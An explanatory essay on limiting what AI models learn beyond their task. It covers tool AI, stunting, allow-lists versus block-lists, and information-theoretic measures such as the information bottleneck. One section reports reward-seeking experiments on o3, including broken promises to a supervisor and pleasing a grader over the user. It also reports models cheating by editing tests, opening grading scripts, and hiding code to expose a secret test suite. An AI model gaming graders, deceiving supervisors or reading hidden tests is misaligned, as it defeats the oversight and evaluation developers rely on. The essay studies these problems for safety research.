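# Penalising a model for learning information its task does not need

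## The proposal and the idea of tool AI

An AI model that helps engineers design bridges needs to know about steel, soil and wind, but not about how to persuade people. But a company that wants such an assistant will usually build it on a general language model, which has learned from so much human writing that it also knows a fair amount about persuasion, poisons, computer break-ins and how AI companies run models like itself. One proposal in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is to train the model to keep what its job requires and penalise it for learning anything else. The result should be closer to a tool than to an all-purpose agent.

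The *intended goal* is the job the developers want done, in this case designing sound bridges. *Off-task information* is anything the model could learn that doesn't help with that goal. The intended goal differs from the score that training increases, and much of the worry comes from this difference. Suppose reviewers grade the model's designs. Better bridges earn better grades, but so does a report that flatters the reviewers or hides a weak joint in an appendix. A model that doesn't understand how reviewers think will find it much harder to produce the flattering report.

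*Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a short sketch from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the worry more generally. When a capable reasoner is given a task in a restricted domain, its solution may not stay inside that domain. The system may alter its own sensors instead of what they measure, or influence the people around it. One of the sketch's test cases is a system that does chemistry or engineering inside a sealed box while learning nothing about the outside world beyond a simple model of it. The computer that runs the system is outside the box, so the system shouldn't learn about its own hardware either. Another example is a social network's newsfeed algorithm that improves its analytics figures without learning human psychology past some baseline.

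### What training does

Modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and pass them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. The *weights* are the billions of stored numbers that determine this arithmetic. They stay the same from one input to the next and hold whatever the network keeps from its training. A *representation* is the set of intermediate numbers the network computes for one particular input. So a fact about persuasion can stay in the weights indefinitely and appear in a representation only when an input makes it relevant. Some methods penalise the model for information in its representations, while others, including a distillation scheme of Eric Drexler's, limit what the weights hold.

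Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model, the loss usually depends on the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and 1/8 gives three bits. The training software works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The procedure doesn't check whether a piece of knowledge is useful to bridge builders. If knowing how con artists talk makes crime novels slightly easier to predict, the weights will shift to hold that knowledge. "Knowing" a subject here only means that the weights hold information that improves the model's output on it.

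A *penalty* is an extra term in the loss. The training software then minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × Q

where Q is a measured quantity that the developers want small, and λ, the *penalty weight*, sets how much it counts. Take some made-up numbers. One setting of the weights has a task loss of 2.00 and a Q of 10; a rival setting has a task loss of 2.05 and a Q of 4. With λ at 0.001 the totals are 2.010 and 2.054, so training favours the setting with more of Q. With λ at 0.01 they are 2.10 and 2.09, and training gives up a little accuracy to get rid of most of Q. The arithmetic is easy. Finding a Q that tracks off-task information, rather than information of every kind, is not.

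Developers usually train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict a huge and varied body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, chosen for the behaviour they want. They can limit what the model learns either early in training, so that the weights never take in the unwanted material, or later, when they have to remove material it has already learned.

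### Tool AI from Karnofsky to Aguirre

The hope of getting useful work from a very capable AI without letting it act freely in the world is older than today's language models. Its best-known statement is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute expected an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, to reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had, so it wanted to work out a safe goal in advance. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred excellent experts had checked the goal, and he thought the institute had overlooked a better option.

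The model for that option was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs with two instructions that differ only in the second. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. On this account, a tool has no motive to mislead anyone, because neither instruction tells it to make anything happen in the world. Some critics had objected that a tool might gather data in dangerous ways. Karnofsky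 answered that D is fixed, and that a tool that would do better with more data can recommend collecting it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Yudkowsky counted four parts of the imagined program that nobody had explained: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts consequences, one that searches for plans, and one that explains the chosen plan. The last is the most relevant here. To carry out the harmless-sounding instruction "Describe the plan to the user", a machine would have to do something closer to modelling the user and the world, then selecting the output that brings the user's beliefs into line with the facts. A program that does this well predicts how people react to what they read. If its scoring is slightly off, it may choose its words for the reaction they will produce. Yudkowsky borrowed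 an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the machine gives a hopeless prognosis because it predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide, ending the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky claimed that "just make suggestions" leaves most of the safety problem unsolved, but not that any particular failure of this sort was certain.

In his reply, Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because human approval is often too slow or adds too little. AI companies now put a lot of effort into agents, which supports Yudkowsky on this point.

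Karnofsky's tool and his agent share their first instruction, a point neither he nor Yudkowsky dwelt on. Both run the same calculation on the same data, so the tool can have all the information the agent has, including how to persuade people. Much of the force of Yudkowsky's objection comes from this, because a program that selects explanations and also has a rich model of its reader can steer the reader. Without that model the danger is smaller, but the explanations will probably be worse.

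Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea of restricting D in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name *stunting*. He listed it among the ways of controlling an AI by limiting its abilities, along with "boxing" (cutting its contact with the outside world), arranging its incentives, and "tripwires" that shut it down when it crosses a set limit. In a summary of the chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher gives slow hardware, reduced memory and limits on the kind of data the AI can process as examples of stunting. Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because a system limited too much would be just another piece of dumb software, while one limited too little might overcome the handicap.

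The proposal comes directly from the version that limits data, which Danaher calls data deprivation. Bostrom's example was an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry, and he doubted that it would stay ignorant of everything else. A data set that looks narrow to its makers may contain circumstantial clues about the world it came from, or bear on other fields in ways nobody has noticed. A sufficiently intelligent AI might also work out a great deal by reasoning alone. These objections were about a superintelligence and apply with less force to a weaker model, but they grow stronger with the abilities that make a model worth restricting.

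Bostrom also discussed tool AI in its own right. In *Superintelligence 16*, a discussion in an online reading group on his book, one participant took his argument to be that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so powerful tools would end up behaving like agents in the ways that matter. Another comment there gives the intuition that tools are safer because they are much more transparent, so someone running a constraint solver can be fairly confident that no agent will emerge during the search. That reassurance does not apply well to neural networks, because nobody can read their weights like a program.

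Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the phrase a different meaning in *Keep the Future Human*. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that governments should stop companies from building systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He uses "tool AI" for the remaining systems, provided that their makers keep them controllable enough for their power. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of the least worrying kinds. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is superhuman at that game but can't do anything else. Aguirre says that tools are not inherently unsafe, which is weaker than calling them safe, and likens them to a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger.

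Aguirre takes control to mean that people stay closely involved and keep the key decisions, and that any autonomy the system has comes with a guarantee that gives a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He would enforce this mainly through law and hardware, with hard caps on the computation that goes into AI and strict liability for the makers of the most dangerous systems. His proposal would mostly not restrict what a permitted model learns, although he counts AlphaGo as a tool precisely because it knows only about Go.

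### Limiting what a system does and limiting what it knows

The word "tool" covers two restrictions, and a system can meet one without the other. Karnofsky limited what a system does of its own accord, while Bostrom's example of a peptide chemist limits what information a system has. An auction bot has very little information but spends money without asking for approval. A question-answering model that has learned most of what is on the internet takes no action, but it can still explain to a stranger how to culture a pathogen.

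A limit on action is also easy to undo. If a programmer replaces "execute A" with "display A", another programmer can reverse the change. Turning a language model into an agent takes little more than a program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports the results to it. Restoring the ability to act doesn't give the model knowledge that was never in its weights. But a limit on knowledge gives no protection inside the permitted domain, so a bridge model with authority to order steel can still order the wrong steel.

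Limiting what a model knows also differs from training it to refuse. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish *suppressing* a capability from *removing* it. A model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge, and whether it answers depends on context, which is why attackers disguise harmful requests as educational ones. If the knowledge were removed, a disguised request could not draw it out. Siddiqui and colleagues add that removal methods may also leave traces that later resurface.

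### Allow-lists, block-lists and least privilege

There are two ways to limit what a model knows. A *block-list restriction*, which safety researchers also call active scoping, specifies what the model must not know and leaves the rest alone. An *allow-list restriction*, or passive scoping, specifies what the model may know and excludes everything else. For the bridge model, a block-list might name persuasion, pathogens and computer intrusion, while an allow-list would name structural mechanics, materials, surveying, building codes and enough English to read a brief. An allow-list can be long. One for a school tutor could cover the whole curriculum and still leave out methods for making a virus more lethal.

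Developers face the same choice when preparing training data. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast filtering, in which developers collect as much data as possible and then remove the undesirable part, with curation, in which they start from the abilities they want and collect data for those.

A block-list fails when its author forgets something. In *Superintelligence 13*, an earlier discussion in the same reading group, one participant listed taboo subjects for a stunted AI, including weapons, genetics, chip design and structured programming languages. Another replied that the ban on programming languages might be impossible to enforce, because analysing structure is probably an integral part of general intelligence. The list's author conceded that the AI could invent its own programming language and proposed a monitor to detect this, but each such fix adds another thing that somebody has to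 anticipate.

The principle of least privilege is an old way to protect computer systems against dangers that nobody has anticipated. According to *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026), each request should get only the minimum access it needs to achieve its goal. For example, a payroll program may read only the salary file. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that program still can't use it to reach the mail server, even if nobody knew about the flaw beforehand.

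Adriano Hernandez, in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks* (2025), a master's thesis at MIT, applies the principle to what a model knows. Developers would specify the knowledge and capabilities that a system should retain, and everything else would be off by default. Hernandez argues that current safeguards mostly restrict known dangers, so developers have to foresee every attack and every unwanted ability, which they can't do. The main attraction of an allow-list is that it doesn't require this foresight. For example, the bridge model's allow-list would leave out "how the company's own servers work" even if nobody had thought to block it.

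Other recent work uses the same principle to restrict different things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to agents: an agent should have only the capabilities that its current task needs, and anything more should require explicit authorisation. Its practical guidance covers permissions, file access and isolated computing environments, so it limits what the agent can do. Rauba and colleagues restrict the model itself but do not remove its knowledge. They approximate each chosen weight matrix W by a product of two smaller matrices, BA, and for a given request let the model use only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A. Lowering g weakens the model, and setting it to its maximum restores the full model. This reversibility is useful to a company that serves many kinds of customer, but it also means that anyone who controls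 the setting or steals the weights can use the full model.

Anything forgotten when writing an allow-list is missing from the product, so mistakes make it less useful, whereas mistakes in a block-list leave some danger in place. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that curation can't cover every ability developers might want. An allow-list is also harder to turn into a training procedure than a block-list. In the discussion of *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, one commenter calls an allow-list version clearly "way more reliable", while another sees no good way to censor everything outside a domain rather than specific, named things. Both seem right, and the second problem is why the definition of "needed" matters so much.

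All this goes against current practice. AI systems used to be built for a single task, such as playing a game, forecasting the weather or predicting how proteins fold. The field has since moved to general models that serve as the base for other systems. Today's leading models are agents that write software, search the web and operate other programs. Companies sell them on their breadth, and competition also favours general models. Rauba and colleagues observe that developers almost never follow least privilege when they deploy language models, and instead give every user access to the same weights, whatever the request.

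Researchers have also studied block-lists more than allow-lists. It is fairly simple to pick one dangerous subject, try to keep a model ignorant of it, and test the model on that subject and a few others. Testing an allow-list properly would mean checking that the model is ignorant of everything not on it. Hernandez found little research on allow-list methods that edit a model after training. Most of the available experiments therefore measure how well developers can exclude a danger they have already named. Far fewer test whether an allow-list protects against dangers they haven't named, which is its main appeal.

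## Defining the information a task needs

Before developers can penalise a model for learning off-task information, they need a definition of "off-task" that a training program can compute. The most exact definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. It gives a clear answer for coin flips but a less clear one for bridges, partly because facts about the world are related to one another, but mainly because training rewards whatever raises the score.

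### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable is the average surprise, in bits, of learning its value. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits, because heads is unsurprising. A language model's loss can be measured in bits too, and entropy is the lowest average loss that a predictor can reach if it knows only the probabilities.

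*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Two separate coin flips have a mutual information of zero. A fair flip and an exact copy of it have a mutual information of 1 bit.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses these quantities to define what a good representation keeps. X is the input, Y is the right answer to the task, and Z is the representation the network computes from X. A *sufficient* representation has I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so it keeps all the information the input has about the answer. A *minimal sufficient* representation is a sufficient one with the smallest possible I(Z;X), so it holds as little information about the input as a sufficient representation can. A *nuisance*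 is a variable that affects the input but has no mutual information with the answer. If the task is to name the animal in a photograph, the lighting is usually a nuisance.

### Four coin flips

Suppose the input is four fair coin flips and the task is to say whether the first two differ. The input has 4 bits of entropy. The answer has 1 bit, and the input settles it completely, so I(X;Y) = 1. Here are some things a network could keep:

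| What the network keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the answer | Off-task bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four flips | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The first two flips | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the first two differ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first flip only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the input is four independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the task is to predict whether the first two differ, a representation that keeps only that answer is minimal and sufficient. A full copy of the input is also sufficient, but it holds 3 bits that the task doesn't need. A penalty on the size of the representation would push the network to drop them.

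Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient representation can hold at most I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. The limit for the full copy is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. The first, third and fourth flips together reach it, because they are independent of the answer and the copy holds all of them. The limit for the minimal representation is zero. A developer who removes the surplus information therefore removes all information about every nuisance, including those nobody thought of, which is what an allow-list is supposed to do.

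The table also shows a problem with defining "needed" by going through facts one at a time. Each flip on its own leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, but the two together determine it. A developer who tested each flip separately would wrongly discard both.

Suppose there is also a sensitive variable S, which the developers would rather the model didn't reveal, and which equals the answer 90% of the time. S has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about S. The minimal representation therefore reveals 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about S. No sufficient representation can reveal less, because anyone who can read the answer from it can guess S correctly nine times in ten. Achille and Soatto's limit doesn't apply to S, because S has mutual information with the answer and so isn't a nuisance. The developers could make the network reverse its answer at random one time in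 ten. It would then reveal only 0.32 bits about S, but it would also hold only 0.53 bits about the answer.

Counting bits has two further weaknesses as a way to decide what a model may know. First, the number of bits doesn't measure danger. Three surplus bits about coin flips are harmless, but the one missing step in a recipe for nerve gas may take very few bits to write down. Second, the count is an average over the inputs that developers expect, so it gives little weight to knowledge that is rarely needed. Suppose an unusual kind of clay matters in one bridge brief out of a thousand, where it settles an even choice between two foundations. Knowing about the clay then saves about 0.001 bits of loss per brief. Strict sufficiency would keep this knowledge, but any approximate version could discard it with almost no loss of measured accuracy, and a bridge on that clay could then get the wrong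 foundation.

### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information also doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they are noise to everyone else.

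Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a particular reader. The reader has a set V of prediction methods that it can use, for example all neural networks of a certain size. The *usable information* from X to Y is

I_V(X→Y) = (lowest average loss on Y without X) − (lowest average loss on Y with X)

where both losses are the best that any method in V can reach. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. For a reader with fewer methods it can be much smaller.

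Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, would score each of the four coin flips separately and add up the scores. A reader of this kind can extract nothing from the full copy about whether the first two flips differ, because neither flip is evidence on its own, even though the two together determine the answer. Once a network has computed the answer, the same reader can extract the whole bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, whereas processing data can never increase its mutual information with anything. Much of what a neural network does is make information already present in its input usable by its later layers.

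Usable information is more practical than mutual information for measuring off-task information in a training loss, because mutual information is very hard to estimate for the long lists of numbers inside a network. To estimate usable information, one can train a predictor from V and measure how well it does. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error that typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

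But a result obtained with one reader may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues studied methods that remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, from a representation by training against a network that tries to predict it. On three datasets common in fairness research, the kind of network used in training mostly failed to predict the attribute from the cleaned representations, but other kinds could still extract information about it. For the proposal, the relevant readers include the model's own later layers and anyone who obtains the weights and trains them further. A developer who certifies a model with a weak reader learns little about what these other readers can extract.

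*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a conditional version of usable information, which counts only what a reader can get from a representation beyond what another variable already provides. This seems the fairer standard for a variable like S, because the correct answer reveals 0.53 bits about S whatever the network does, and it is reasonable to penalise the network only for what it reveals beyond that.

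### Value of information

A different approach is to ask whether knowing a fact would improve decisions, given what the system can already observe. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this *value of information* that needs only a diagram of causes and effects.

The diagram has a node for each variable, one for the system's decision, and one for its *utility*, the number the system should maximise. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means that the system observes the variable before deciding. To test a variable, one adds an arrow from it to the decision, holds fixed the decision and everything else the system observes, and checks whether any path still connects the variable to the utility. An observed variable in the middle of a chain of arrows blocks a path. So do two arrows that meet head to head, unless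 the system observes the variable where they meet or something downstream of it. If every path is blocked, a system that decides optimally gains nothing from observing the variable.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their imaginary cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction. Gender has no value of information, although the university includes it as an input, because it has no effect on the grade. The quality of education does have value, because it directly affects the grade and the university can't observe it. Race has no value because it affects the grade only through the high school, which is already an input.

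Suppose the university now hides the high school from the predictor, to stop it from treating applicants differently by race. Race then becomes useful for predicting the grade, so it acquires value of information. Whether a system needs one fact depends on which others it has, and removing one can make another worth having, so developers have to assess an allow-list as a whole.

A fact can also fail this test and still affect the output. When the high school is an input to the predictor, race affects every optimal prediction through it, even though adding an applicant's race as an input wouldn't improve the predictions. A developer who wants predictions that don't depend on race at all needs a stricter test. Everitt and colleagues provide one, which removes the links from useless observations and then checks whether any path runs from race to the decision.

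The value test works better for the coins than a fact-by-fact search does. Learning the first flip raises the system's accuracy from 50% to 100% if it can see the second flip, and is worthless if it can't. But the test requires someone to draw the diagram, and nobody can draw one for everything a language model picks up from a large part of the internet. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to know the causal relationships, that diagrams don't handle changing relationships well, and that the results don't show how strong an incentive is. Developers need to know roughly how strong it is to set a penalty weight. The diagrams are probably most useful for a bounded system whose inputs somebody can list, which is also the kind of system allow-lists are meant for.

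### Facts that bear on one another

The high-school example has a single detour between race and grades, but the real world has far more. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) discusses an AI that doesn't model some chosen part of reality, or models it only crudely. Suppose you want an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in your basement. But your electricity bill depends on the freezer down there, and the smell in the hallway depends on the damp. Yudkowsky guesses that many simple solutions would lead the AI to build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job, because that would improve its other predictions.

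His other example is an excellent mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The developers would have to damage its arithmetic to keep it ignorant of this one fact. An old check called casting out nines adds up a number's digits, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so 333 is divisible by 9 and so not prime. The mathematician would have to avoid this check whenever it saw 333, and it isn't clear what it should do if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

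The sensitive variable in the coin example is a mild case of the same thing, with a single link of known strength. For the bridge model, one of the links is crowd behaviour. Footbridges can sway when many people fall into step, so an engineer has to know something about how people respond to each other and to the movement of the ground. This is very different from knowing how to persuade someone to hand over their savings, but nobody can draw an exact line between structural engineering and psychology.

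Yudkowsky also concedes that in practice developers usually have a reason for excluding information, and that some level of exclusion will be good enough for that reason. This helps the proposal a good deal, because developers who worry that a model may manipulate its programmers don't need it to know nothing about people. They might accept a crude model of people, such as one that predicts crowds on a footbridge, if it is too crude to plan a deception with. A model can also infer withheld facts from permitted ones, so "good enough" has to allow for some reconstruction.

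A forum reply, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, is more pessimistic. It describes a limited superintelligence whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant alien superintelligences. The system notices an odd gap in its own thinking, suspects that a hostile intelligence put it there, and removes it out of loyalty to its makers. The story assumes a system that can inspect and rebuild its own mind, and its author admits that it is only one scenario, with obvious objections to generalising from it. The problem is somewhat plausible for a block that leaves the surrounding knowledge intact, because the gap is then easier to notice than it would be if the model lacked the whole subject.

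### Facts, skills and tendencies

So far "information" has mostly meant facts. Developers may also want to exclude skills, such as writing code that breaks into computers, and tendencies, such as lying.

The measures above describe skills poorly. A model that can do long division doesn't have to store whether 333 is prime, and a model that can break a cipher doesn't have to contain any facts about a particular intercepted message. Decrypting the message adds nothing to the mutual information between it and the opponent's plans, but creates usable information where there was almost none. So excluding a skill means limiting what a model can compute, and general skills are the hardest to limit because the permitted work depends on them. The bridge model has to write and debug programs that simulate loads, and much of that ability carries over to other programs.

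A count of bits captures a model's tendencies even less well than its skills. A model can know a great deal about lying and never lie, or know almost nothing about people and still flatter them because training happened to reward agreeable phrases. Removing knowledge can make a bad tendency less effective, since a poorly informed model's lies are easier to catch, but it doesn't create a good tendency. The definition of off-task information is therefore fairly clear for facts, but for skills it needs the reader-relative measure and some judgement, and developers need a different method for tendencies.

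### The score and the intended goal

All these definitions refer to a right answer or a utility. The proposal works only if that answer or utility represents the intended goal, but only the score is available during training.

A diagram of the bridge model shows the difference. The soil and the design determine whether the bridge is sound, and its soundness and the reviewers' tastes together determine the grade. If the developer marks soundness as the utility, the reviewers' tastes have no value of information under Everitt and colleagues' test. The only path from the tastes to soundness goes through the grade, and it is blocked there because both arrows point into the grade. If the developer instead marks the grade as the utility, the path from the tastes is open and the test gives the opposite result.

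Suppose a careless grader marks the answers in the coin example. When the third flip is tails, the grader accepts only the right answer. When it is heads, the grader accepts only "they differ", which is wrong half the time. To get full marks, a network must output "they differ" whenever the first two flips differ or the third is heads. This output has 0.81 bits of entropy. It carries 0.31 bits about the right answer and 0.31 bits about the third flip, which determines how the grader marks. The representation is minimal and sufficient for the score, so a penalty on surplus information would not remove what the network has learned about the grader.

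Something like this can happen in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether this training teaches a model to please its grader. By *reward-seeking* they mean how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary observation can't reveal this, because a model that serves the developers and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

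So they drove the two apart. They took OpenAI's o3 model at four points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. At each point they trained pairs of copies on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code, and if R is the rate of single quotation marks,

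grader gap = R(grader wants single, leadership double) − R(grader wants double, leadership single)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed two parties in conflict because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

Across 14 coding tests and three points of style, the gap in the grader's favour grew between early and late training, whether the rival was the leadership, users or an invented European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those rivals against each other. The most striking figures came from an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. Over the same period, the rate of broken promises rose from 40% to 87% for the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards finished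 tasks, and fell from 24% to 9% for the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a simpler case. A user asks a late version of the model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4.

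The researchers also checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour on one point of style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had internalised the training less.

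The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, and it was weaker on some of the coding tests than on others. The tasks were mostly short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Either Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking or the method missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning *can* teach a model to please its grader, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

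The researchers planted the beliefs about the grader themselves, so these experiments measure what a model does with such knowledge rather than how it acquires it. Højmark and colleagues also collect findings from other work that bear more directly on how models acquire it. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally represents training environments that are easier to cheat in differently from those that are harder, and that this difference grew during training. When the company's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Much as in the coin example, the information about the grader was helping the model earn reward, so a penalty that spared whatever helps the score would tend to spare it too.

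Models also search for the information. In some of the tests, versions of o3 searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. During testing by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the contents of a secret test suite. A model with nothing about graders in its weights could still read a grading script it had access to, so limits on what a model knows need to be paired with some limits on what it can access.

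Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with more reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader scores well in many different environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. If Højmark and colleagues are right, a model trained for one bounded job should gain less from a general understanding of graders than a model trained for thousands, though it could still learn the quirks of its one grader.

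Developers can sometimes remove a harmful incentive by changing what a system is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by shifting its users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, so that it gains nothing by manipulating them. The system still needs to know what its users like, and the method relies on the predictions being free of the effects of earlier recommendations.

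If developers can't fix the score, they could judge usefulness by a measure that isn't used in training, such as a panel of engineers who inspect a sample of finished designs. This is slow and expensive, and if the panel's verdicts are fed back into training, the model will be trained to win the panel's approval too. A cheaper option is to define the graders, the operators and the training process as off-task, and to penalise information about them even when it improves the score. Developers would then have to specify in advance which information they don't want the model to learn, so even a strict allow-list probably needs a short block-list within it.

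## Penalising information in the model's internal representations

Developers who can define the right answer to a task can train a network towards a minimal sufficient representation. The training objective rewards each bit of information the representation holds about the answer and penalises each bit it holds about the input. In *The information bottleneck method* (1999), Tishby, Pereira and Bialek worked out the mathematics of this trade-off. The "bottleneck" is the limited set of codes through which any information the input gives about the answer must pass.

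The choice of answer determines which information is relevant. A recording of speech holds far more bits than its transcript. If the answer is the transcript, the representation should keep the words and drop the voice, whereas it should do roughly the opposite if the answer is the speaker's identity. Choosing the answer acts as an allow-list, so nobody has to list the coughs and traffic noise that the network should ignore.

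### Scoring the four coins

For a representation Z of an input X with right answer Y,

score = I(Z;Y) − β × I(Z;X)

where β is the penalty weight. (Tishby and colleagues put β on the other term, so in their paper a larger β means less compression.) If the input is four coin flips and the task is to say whether the first two differ, the scores are:

| What the network keeps | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1.5 |
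|---|---|---|---|
| All four flips | 1 | 0.6 | −5 |
| The first two flips | 1 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Whether the first two differ | 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| The first flip only | 0 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a full copy of the input scores as well as the answer alone, so training doesn't favour discarding anything. For any β between 0 and 1, such as 0.1, the answer alone scores higher. Above 1, the best representation is empty. A representation can't hold more bits about the answer than about the input, so the penalty for storing any information is larger than the reward.

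Real tasks also involve weak evidence. Suppose one bit of a bridge brief, such as which bank a soil sample came from, reduces the uncertainty about the best foundation by only 0.05 bits. Keeping that bit is worthwhile at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1. The penalty weight therefore sets how useful evidence must be for the network to keep it, and an engineer may well want evidence that a high weight would discard.

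### A version for neural networks

Tishby and colleagues also found the form of the best representation for any β. This representation gives two inputs similar codes to the extent that they lead to similar predictions about the answer. The eight coin sequences in which the first two flips differ therefore share one code, and the other eight share another. But the method needs the probability of every combination of input and answer, which nobody has for photographs or text. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces both terms of the score with estimates that can be used as an ordinary training loss.

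The first part of the network, the *encoder*, produces a noisy representation. For each number in the representation it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the computer draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread:

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is standard random noise. The noise gives the encoder a way to discard information, because a larger spread makes it harder to tell from z what the input was. Since ε doesn't depend on the weights, the training software can still work out how a change to each weight would alter z.

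The method also needs a *prior*, which is a distribution for z that stays the same whatever the input. Alemi and colleagues used a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. If the encoder produced exactly this distribution for every input, z would reveal nothing. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the encoder's distribution and the prior. For a single number it is

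KL = ½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in natural units, which convert to bits when divided by 0.69. The average KL over all inputs is never lower than I(Z;X), so training that pushes it down also limits the information about the input.

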